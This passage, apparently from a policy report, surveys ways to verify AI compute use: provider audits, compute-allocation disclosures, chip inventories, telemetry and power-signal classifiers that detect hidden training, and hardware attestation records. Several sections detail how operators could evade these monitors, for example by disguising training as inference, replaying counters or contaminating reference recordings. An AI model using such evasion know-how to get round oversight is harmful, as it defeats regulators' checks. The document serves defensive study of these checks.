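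Avellar and Grunewald think a regulator could have this audit running within about a year, and suggest limiting it to heavy users in places with a high risk of prohibited uses. They rate its effectiveness as medium, based on judgement rather than testing. That rating seems fair, because the provider carries out every step and both the logs and the bills come from its own systems. The audit would catch clerical mistakes and stray jobs, but a provider that wanted to hide a customer could remove that customer from both records.

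Providers could also understate their compute by assuming a low default utilisation rate. Assuming 25 per cent where 35 would be realistic would lower every total by more than a quarter, so the regulator should set the default. The reporting delay is a bigger limitation. The 10,000-chip job in the example passes 10^25 FLOP after 33 days, and a twice-yearly report might not reach BIS until five months after that. This delay is tolerable for a limit on how much a provider supplies over a year, but the report would come too late for anyone who wants to intervene during a run.

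### Sorting compute by purpose

Compute totals for each customer do not show what the customer did with the chips, which is the main question for some policies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to begin "pacing", or deliberately delaying the arrival of more capable AI. A company might agree, for example, to use no more than 10 per cent of its compute for AI research, and enforcing that limit would require knowing the percentage it actually used.

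Lifland argues that nearly all pacing proposals need these disclosures, even those that do not mention compute. A company that promised not to use a new model internally for some months could break the promise on chips that nobody was monitoring.

A week later, on 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a detailed design. Each log entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research jobs would also list the code and datasets. Entries for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, would list the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and whether the output is used for training. The log would also keep transcripts, except where the company has promised the customer not to retain them.

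Each research job would also link to any jobs or AI agents that it started, and to the agent that started it. These links matter more than they would have a year or two ago, because some experiments may now have no human who ordered them directly. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August 2026, by the company's own index.

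The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a single unit, such as H100-hours. Dean and Larsen's sample log includes a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 hardware. If each GPU-hour counts as 2.5 H100-hours, the ratio of the two chips' peak 16-bit speeds, the job comes to 240,000 H100-hours, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation.

The rate used to convert between chips can change the share of compute a company reports for each activity. Suppose a company does 100 hours of customer work on an H100 and 100 hours of research on a Blackwell GPU. If one Blackwell hour counts as 2.5 H100 hours, research takes 71 per cent of the company's compute. If it counts as 2, research takes 67 per cent. Peak speed is a reasonable basis for the rate in training jobs, but memory speed often limits inference, so a company could defend more than one rate. Dean and Larsen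 want companies to publish the rates they use.

Sorting the work by purpose is the most contentious step. Dean and Larsen would have a mixture of AI and human reviewers separate "capabilities" work, which makes AI more capable, from everything else. They count work that improves both capabilities and safety as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also favor a broad definition, because a company under a limit will reframe its projects to stay outside it. They would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Counting everything an AI company does would be the most robust rule, but they reject it because they want companies to be free to spend compute on safety and to let outsiders use the models, which spreads knowledge of what the models can do.

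After sorting, the company estimates how much of its compute was idle because of spare machines, breakdowns or new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example of a finished disclosure, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent to serving customers, 4 per cent to classifiers that look for misuse and 4 per cent to other research, while 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent is customer use that feeds back into training. They evidently count this as capabilities work too, since they give the capabilities share without pacing as 66 per cent. With pacing, the share in their example falls to 20 per cent.

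One proposal is to publish a disclosure every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and a list of any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that a large research project hidden under a harmless label would be more likely to be picked than a small one.

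Some disclosures already exist, though not in this form. Infobae reports Anthropic's finding that 6 per cent of its research and development compute went to safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026. The company's filing for its stock market listing covers the first half of 2026, but in dollars. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in that period, including $2.4 billion on serving customers. The site estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use.

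A company can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors in a filing, an advantage Dean and Larsen want for all such reports. But dollar figures reflect the price of chips as well as the amount of computing. Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool among uses.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to game the figures. That would be accurate enough to enforce a limit on research, because the error is much smaller than the gap between 66 and 20 per cent. It would be less adequate for enforcing a threshold on training runs. If the 6 per cent is a share of all a company's compute, and the company has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, as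 Epoch AI estimates for the New Carlisle site, the error amounts to 42,000 chips. At 35 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough to train a leading model.

### Reconciliation and the chip inventory

Lifland points out that an auditor of these disclosures needs to check that the visible compute went where the company claims and that there is no other compute the auditor can't see. Reconciliation, the bookkeeping method proposed for treaties, is a way to check both.

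A site with 10,000 chips has 3,360,000 chip-hours available in two weeks. Suppose it logs 3,050,000 hours of work and 240,000 idle hours. That leaves 70,000 hours, or 2 per cent, unexplained. H100s at 35 per cent utilisation would perform less than 10^23 FLOP in that time, under 1 per cent of the EU threshold, and an auditor might reasonably ignore the gap unless it recurred. The idle hours deserve more suspicion, because a company could log secret work as idle time. Power readings would help detect this, since an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

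The calculation depends on the site's declared chip count being correct. If a site has 12,000 chips and declares 10,000, its records can still balance while the undeclared 2,000 perform 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days. Trustworthy inventories are rare. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS holds export licences and shipping records, which show how many chips went to a buyer over the years but not how many are in a building today. US rules do not generally require exporters to keep inventory logs, but one scheme requires approved foreign data centres to keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this requirement.

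Inspectors can check serial numbers against the inventory, but operators can fake the equipment. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with links to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators replaced servers already sent illegally to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The same trick would work against a compute audit. The missing chips would stay on the inventory, and an invented log would account for their hours, while they could be training a model elsewhere.

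Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of visitors and staff against a list submitted in advance, examine the stickers for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. An even better check is to have a chip that is switched on prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key.

Another proposal would avoid site visits. A regulator would pick chips at random by serial number and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The burden should be small, as data centres already replace failed chips. One cited study found that about 0.45 per cent of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs needed replacing each year.

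If a regulator asks to see 20 chips chosen at random from the list, and a fifth of the listed chips are gone, the request has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that the owner cannot produce. If only 1 per cent are gone, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and the regulator would need to ask for about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the owner. These figures hold only if the owner cannot produce a convincing substitute for a missing chip.

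A regulator that requests the return of randomly chosen chips can detect missing chips but not undeclared ones, because it can only request chips on its list. To find undeclared chips, it would need sales records from manufacturers and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, but they concede that covering resales between foreign companies may take more cooperation than some governments will give.

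### What a FLOP total misses

Even with a perfect count of compute, a regulator would be unsure how capable a model is. For example, most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says outsiders have typically overestimated their compute. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years, though compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

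Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so models below a fixed compute threshold can become more capable every year. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, escaped regulation because the rules relied on that threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, and it expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals.

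A lower threshold means more customers to watch. A 90-day run on H100s at 35 per cent utilisation needs about 37,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 3,700 to reach 10^25. With Blackwell GPUs, 1,500 are enough to reach 10^25, and far more data centres have that many.

The day after Kaplan's article, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Writing on the online forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, the user feared that clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, if they could not already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and that the largest might still exceed 10^26. If both are right, monitoring the biggest clusters would still catch the most capable models when they first appear, but not the smaller runs that later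 match them with better methods.

The discussion also showed how much a FLOP total depends on what it includes. According to backslashN, Anthropic had to clarify that its figure covered the training that follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. That later training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A total may also leave out compute used elsewhere, such as to train a larger model whose answers the new model learned from.

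OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure other than FLOP totals. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in a collection it did not train on. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while its recent models are below 0.8. Better algorithms and more chips both lower the loss, but a FLOP total doesn't reflect better algorithms.

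Kaplan welcomed the data but argued that loss is also an incomplete measure, because it does not account for reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of loss with an index of capability after training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests on finished models and auditors who work inside the company.

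A regulator would learn more about a model from any of these than from its FLOP total, but getting them requires running the model or working inside the company. A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours without doing either.

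## Recognising training from telemetry and physical signals

A verifier who doubts the purpose a customer has entered in a usage record can try to recognise the job from its physical effects. A chip training a model draws power, heats up and moves data in a different pattern from one answering users' questions or simulating the weather. Researchers can now tell these patterns apart quite reliably on one chip or one server, but their largest test covered eight chips, and the results for whole data centres come from simulations.

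### Why training looks different

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, they work out how each weight should change. They then update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. The update also shows up as a brief drop in power, while the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory.

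In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together at high power, then pause to exchange results, and their power draw falls by about 30 per cent. This cycle repeats about once a second throughout the run. Inference usually lacks this regular pattern because users' requests arrive at random and differ in length.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large training runs from telemetry. Their best evidence was a classifier, trained on more than 3,000 jobs in MIT's Supercloud data, that was right 95 per cent of the time. However, it distinguished between ten AI model designs, not between training and inference. The MIT researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

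### From readings to an alarm

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a regulator could detect hidden training using nine counters that Nvidia chips already keep. The system reads them once a second. They measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the server. Reading them does not slow the job, whereas an earlier method that used more detailed counters made jobs take at least 13 times as long.

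The system then cuts the readings into time windows, usually of 30 seconds, and reduces each window to 166 features. These are summary numbers such as average power, how quickly memory fills up, and how closely each second resembles the one before. The patterns over time are essential because other work can look like training in a single snapshot. When Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 settings of non-training work on an H100, 35 per cent had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training.

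A classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees sorts the windows in two stages. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. The second stage uses only the shape of the readings, not their absolute level, so running a chip at an unusual speed does little to help a customer disguise the work.

The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, and the last step is to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would set it high to avoid wrongly accusing its customers. A common interface should therefore report the probability as well as the verdict, because two providers using the same classifier with different thresholds could reach different verdicts on the same data.

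Across nine Nvidia chip models, the classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as covering only undisguised work, but judging by the number of runs, the results seem to include some disguised runs of kinds the classifier had already seen. The classifier was also at least 99.4 per cent accurate on chip models missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari did not test Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's chips, which leading companies now use for much of their work.

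They then spent five rounds trying to beat their own system, for example by mixing training with other work or making it imitate other programs. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Against disguises it had not seen, it was right 95 per cent of the time on average, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the time when the attackers had studied its inner workings. This is a reason to keep the exact classifier secret, even if the standard that supplies its data is public. Disguised training was easiest to catch on servers with several chips, at 99.6 per cent or better, which is encouraging because training a leading model takes many chips.

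### Readings from outside the chip

All of these figures assume that nobody has tampered with the counters. The assumption is reasonable when a cloud provider checks a customer, who controls the software inside a rented machine but not the machine itself. It fails when a verifier checks the operator, who could replay readings from innocent work, as with Redfish. A better classifier does not help, because the replayed readings are genuine.

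A sensor that belongs to the verifier avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including sorting numbers and idling. Their classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data. The probe took ten million samples a second, but accuracy fell only to about 95 per cent when they kept one sample in 256, which suggests that much cheaper equipment might work.

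Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The exception was a light form of training, which changes only a small part of the model, hidden in a lot of inference. The classifier caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule to detect the dip in power when the weights update.

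Power readings from inside and outside the computer are more useful together. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's power draw at a smart plug with the chip's own readings. For ordinary work, the plug showed about 75 watts more than the chip. Several disguises raised the gap to around 200 watts because they kept the computer's main processor busy, which the chip's counters don't cover.

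### Learning only what is allowed

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different method. The operator declares what a chip will do, the verifier records the chip doing it, and a statistical model that learns only from those recordings flags anything that looks different. An operator who cheats must then make training look like the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

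Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 chip. The detection system was fitted only to the declared work, which was idling and both stages of inference (processing the prompt and generating the answer), with no examples of training. It checked five-second windows and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows of prohibited training, including training hidden by five different strategies.

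On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among periods of declared inference. Kimpson reports that the monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. This count includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on, presumably because of the previous episode.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came while it was idle. The test included less than half an hour of inference. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour.

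The weak point is the reference, the set of recordings from which the system learns what is normal. Some of these recordings train the model, and others set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idling out of both, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time, which is at least an obvious failure. When idling was in the recordings that set the threshold but not in those that trained the model, the unfamiliar readings pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

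A dishonest operator could cause the same silent failure by training during the recording. When training made up only about 5 per cent of the windows that set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the hidden run that most resembled inference. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and establish, without relying on the monitor, that no training was running. They can also test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This exposed the fault when idling had raised the threshold, but not when training had, because the monitor still caught openly run training and missed only the hidden run. The test therefore has to use training that is hard to detect.

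An alarm from this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing set it off almost continuously. The system would suit a treaty that requires operators to declare everything, but not a public cloud whose customers change their work every hour. Even unchanged work can drift from its reference. References that Kimpson built from a few minutes of inference on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

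### When neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) looks for signals that would still work if the operator had modified both the server and the chip. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, rather than reading counters. A chip busy with other work takes longer to answer. On the T4, an older Nvidia chip, puzzles took longer while a small language model was running, and longer still with a larger one.

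In a second test, the verifier fills part of the chip's fast memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer takes longer.

These tests can show that a chip is occupied, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use, not proof. The puzzles also use power and computing time that a customer has paid for, so a provider would probably accept them only for chips that are supposed to be idle. That may be their best use anyway, because an operator that logs secret training as idle time would have trouble answering the puzzles promptly.

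### What a standard would have to specify

Management standards already provide nearly everything counters need, apart from protection against forgery. External sensors need much more physical setup, and their readings depend on their exact placement.

| | Counters read by the operator's software | Sensor owned by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | A named list of counters, with units, for each make of chip | Current or power at a stated point on the supply |
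| How often | Once a second was enough for one server | At least twice a second for a whole site, much faster for a single chip |
| Which chips | Serial number and job number with every reading | A wiring plan that shows which cables feed which chips |
| Protection against faking | Signed readings, and chip software that the operator cannot alter | Seals, a tamper-evident case and repeat visits |
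| Reference data | Labelled examples from each kind of chip | Supervised recordings of the declared work at each site |
| Access to the building | None | Needed to fit, check and repair the sensor |

For both telemetry and physical signals, the standard should include a code for a missing reading, so that a broken sensor is not mistaken for an idle chip. It should also require synchronised clocks, since a verifier may need to align readings from thousands of machines to within a fraction of a second.

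One power reading a minute is enough for an electricity bill, but far too slow to show a power pattern that repeats every second.

### From one chip to a whole site

A power meter on a data centre's main supply would be much simpler than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method borrows from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which look for faint tones that may drift in pitch. It splits five minutes of power readings into 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency near one cycle a second. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next.

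When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without training. To do this, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, so a standard that allowed this slower rate would leave most training runs undetected.

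Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the work done in each step was effective. The best version hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a test that accumulated evidence over a day still caught 87 per cent of the runs. In a small experiment, this method nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model. An operator could also install batteries that smooth the power load, as some may do anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves.

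In the simulation, one job took 90 per cent of the power while eight small training jobs ran in the background. The method still worked when Kimpson and colleagues cut the main job's share to 20 per cent. Commercial cloud sites are harder to monitor because much of the training there is legitimate, so a regulator learns nothing new from detecting that someone is training. The regulator needs to know whose run it is and how large, and neither can be determined from the regular pattern in the power supply. Some inference, such as large batches of questions run overnight, also produces a regular pattern.

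Power draw is also a poor guide to the size of a workload, so it works best alongside other checks. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing an operator could run without making total energy use look suspicious. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, the voltage and other things that the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers found that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It fell to about 6 per cent under the strictest conditions, in which the verifier could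 rerun the declared work and watch how the chips were operating.

Power measurements are even less informative from further away. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously, as do other large electricity users. A utility could see the load without knowing it came from AI, and an operator with its own generators could hide it from the utility.

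### False alarms over 10,000 chips

An error rate that looks small on one chip produces a burdensome number of false alarms across a cluster. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 chips, none of them training. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier checks each chip every 30 seconds and wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of windows, it flags about 306 chips each time, or roughly 880,000 windows a day. Kimpson's monitor would do better, but at one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours it would still produce more than 1,100 an hour.

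Much of this problem would disappear if the verifier looked at chips in groups, since a large run uses thousands at once. If the errors were independent, the number of wrongly flagged chips would nearly always stay between about 250 and 360. A training run on 1,000 of the chips would raise the number of flagged chips to around 1,260, far above that range.

A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent across chips. A provider may run identical inference software on thousands of chips, and a classifier that misjudges one of them will probably misjudge them all. Averaging over more chips would then only make the wrong result look more certain. When Kimpson tried a classifier published by Gargiulo and Kulp, it labelled every window of prompt reading as training. If a company set aside 2,000 chips to read prompts, that classifier would label them a 2,000-chip training run every day.

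A site meter produces fewer alarms because there is only one per site. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute period, it would raise about three false alarms a day. The version that accumulates evidence raised three in 2,000 simulated days. These rates hold only if real inference resembles the simulated inference, which Kimpson and colleagues built themselves and have not checked against measurements.

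With this much uncertainty, an alarm can justify questioning the operator but not ordering a run to stop. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar approach for providers, in which customers declare large jobs, a classifier checks the declarations, and people investigate the doubtful cases.

### A public observatory

Better error rates will require recordings from real clusters, labelled with what the chips were doing. Leading AI companies have such clusters but are unlikely to share the labels, while independent researchers can label only their own jobs, which run on a few chips. A 2026 proposal for an "Open Compute Verification Observatory" would start with publicly funded clusters, which have both the chips and the labels. Its main candidate is Alps, a Swiss machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. The Swiss AI Initiative uses it to develop Apertus, a language model with public weights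 and training data, so there are fewer secrets to protect.

Alps would publish its chip counters alongside a description of each run. Clusters in other countries could join later, and researchers could add power probes, radio emissions, network measurements and signed telemetry. In time, the observatory might become a standards body for measuring compute, as the International Bureau of Weights and Measures is for the kilogram. The proposal is modelled on Galmon, a volunteer network that began monitoring Europe's Galileo navigation satellites after a week-long failure in 2019. The volunteers had a working system within about two months because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the EU publishes the signal format.

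The proposal lists several weaknesses in the comparison. Galileo has to broadcast to work, whereas an operator can keep its telemetry private or never record it. Nobody was trying to fool the Galmon volunteers, but an operator that wanted to hide training could forge its counters. A voluntary scheme would also attract the operators that nobody is worried about. An AI company could even join it to look cooperative and then argue that no stronger check is necessary. The proposal acknowledges that the observatory could not verify a treaty.

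Those objections are sound, but they apply mostly to using the observatory for enforcement, and its more immediate value would be as a test site. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have already published their recordings, all from single chips. A few months of labelled data from Alps would show how often a classifier gives false alarms on thousands of chips doing ordinary work, and whether the errors do come in blocks. But Alps runs research jobs, so its data would not reveal much about a company serving millions of users unless some commercial providers contributed too. Cheats could also use a public archive to practise disguising training, so the organisers might want to hold back some recordings for testing.

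## Attestation and portable signed evidence

Telemetry is least reliable when the operator under inspection controls the software that reports it. Attestation moves part of the reporting into hardware. A chip signs a statement about itself with a key that the operator can't read, so the operator can withhold the statement but can't change it. Attestation works well for identifying a chip and the software on it, but much less well for measuring what the chip has computed.

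### A challenge and a signed answer

In remote attestation, a machine sends such a statement to someone elsewhere, who decides whether to trust the machine. For example, a verifier may want to know whether a server is running an approved metering program, which counts how much its AI chips compute.

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The answer has to include this number, so the operator can't replay yesterday's answer, as it could with Redfish.
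2. The server measures its software. A measurement here is a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. The measuring usually happens in a chain as the machine starts. Permanent code in the hardware hashes the program that loads the operating system, that program hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for the metering program.
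3. A secure part of the processor puts the hashes and the nonce into a report and signs it with its private key. AMD's and Intel's reports each leave 64 bytes for the nonce or other data from the requester.
4. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It then compares the hashes with reference values, the hashes of approved versions of the software.
5. The verifier records a result, and whoever relies on it decides what to do. A regulator might accept the server's meter readings or send an inspector.

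The metering program also needs protection after the check, or the operator could alter it while it runs. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the administrators' software. Some AMD and Intel server processors can protect a whole virtual machine (a rented computer simulated in software) this way by encrypting its memory. Cloud companies sell the protected machines as confidential virtual machines.

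Such an environment could hide a developer's code from the cloud provider while still letting a verifier learn which software is running, but it can't keep the machine available. *SoK*, a study of confidential computing in public clouds (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), notes that the provider can stop a protected machine at any time. The provider could also withhold a verifier's challenge, so a standard would need a deadline for answers and a rule for interpreting a missing answer.

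### Common roles and a common format

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has published a shared vocabulary for attestation. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the roles involved without tying them to any particular manufacturer's processors.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In a check on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | A server or an AI chip |
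| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The publisher of the metering program |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | An auditor, or a cloud provider's attestation service |
| Relying Party | Uses the result to make a decision | A regulator or treaty body |

RFC 9334 uses "Verifier" more narrowly than most writing on AI oversight does. A regulator that leaves the appraisal of evidence to a cloud provider's service is only a Relying Party, and has to trust that service. The RFC also covers uses beyond inspection, such as releasing a decryption key only to a machine that passes appraisal.

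Its section on composite devices is useful for clusters. It describes a large network router with several slots, each of which produces its own evidence. The main slot collects the evidence, adds a description of the layout and sends it all to the Verifier. One machine in a training cluster could likewise collect signed reports from 2,500 servers and their 20,000 chips. That machine could also appraise the other reports itself and pass on only the results, which would reduce traffic but make the whole check depend on its software.

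RFC 9334 is an informational document and does not define a file format, but *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, does. RFC 9711 is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's formal standards track. The token is a signed list of claims about a device, written either in JSON, the text format that Redfish uses, or in a more compact binary form. Anyone who adopts the token can write a profile that specifies which claims must appear, much as a Redfish interoperability profile specifies which readings a server must offer.

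### A signed record for AI agents

The most prominent attempt to apply these standards to AI is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it had taken over the specification from OPAQUE. TRACE's stated purpose is to provide evidence about AI agents and other confidential workloads. The sample record describes an agent that processes payments using one of Anthropic's Claude models.

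| Part of the record | Content in the sample |
|---|---|
| Time and subject | When the software issued the record, and which agent it describes |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of processor, its measurement and a link for checking it |
| Policy | Hash of the rules the agent ran under, and whether the system enforced them |
| Data class | "Confidential" |
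| Tool use | Hash of the transcript, and the number of calls (three) |
| Build history | Who built the software, and how |
| Appraisal | The verifier's name and its result |
| Registry entry | Address in a public log that only accepts additions |
| Key | Public key tied to the record |

The hashes let a company publish a record without publishing its data. An auditor who later obtains the transcript can check that it matches.

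A signed record can contain contradictory fields and still pass a signature check, so a verifier also needs rules for comparing fields. For example, the sample's issue time works out to 23 June 2025, while its registry address is dated 23 June 2026. This mismatch hardly matters in an illustration, but it would in a real record.

TRACE is a version 0.1 draft, and its developers warn that it may change in ways that break existing software. Its software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks, though automated systems inflate such counts. It is unclear who will do the technical work. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

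### What a training record would need

An operator could issue a TRACE record for each server in a training run. The records could show that a given program ran on genuine hardware under a stated policy, but nobody could calculate a FLOP total from them, because the sample record has no fields for the number of chips, the length of the run or the amount of computation. A version for training would need to add these fields.

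| Field to add | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run number shared by every server | Groups thousands of records into one run |
| Signed identity of each AI chip | Lets a verifier count chips and match them to an inventory |
| Start time, end time and regular readings in between | Shows how long the chips worked |
| Active chip-hours, number format and operations counted | Gives a FLOP total |
| Network connections between the chips | Separates one large run from many small jobs |
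| Hashes of the starting and finished weights | Ties the run to a model, and to any earlier run it continues |
| Hash of the previous record | Reveals a deleted record |

The extra data would be manageable. If each of 2,500 servers issued a 10-kilobyte record every hour for 90 days, the run would produce 5.4 million records totaling 54 gigabytes, far less than one checkpoint of a very large model.

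The harder problem is getting trustworthy values into the fields. Much work remains even for the smaller task of attesting a single answer from an AI model. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft also built on RFC 9711, proposes a signed receipt for such an answer. The receipt records hashes of the model, question and answer, plus the time taken and memory used. It covers only the server's main processor, and the draft forbids presenting it as evidence that the AI chip was in a protected mode. The draft also allows only one attestation document per receipt, whereas a training run would need thousands.

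Timing is another weakness. Most systems attest when the software starts, so a receipt signed hours later shows that the key belongs to a machine that passed a check earlier. Tsyrulnikov says the receipt does not show when the computation ran. The receipts carry a sequence number, but it resets whenever the software restarts, and a gap doesn't count as a failure. Large training runs restart often, so a training record would need a stricter rule, which is why the list above includes a hash of the previous record.

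TRACE lists support for AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines and Nvidia's H100, but not for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Logs and lists of ingredients

The European specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (ETSI TS 104 033, 2026) covers platforms for both training and inference. It requires a platform to log events that concern AI assets, such as models and datasets, and to protect the logs from unauthorised access. It only recommends making the logs impossible to alter, or at least making alterations detectable, so an operator could apparently comply while keeping logs that it can rewrite.

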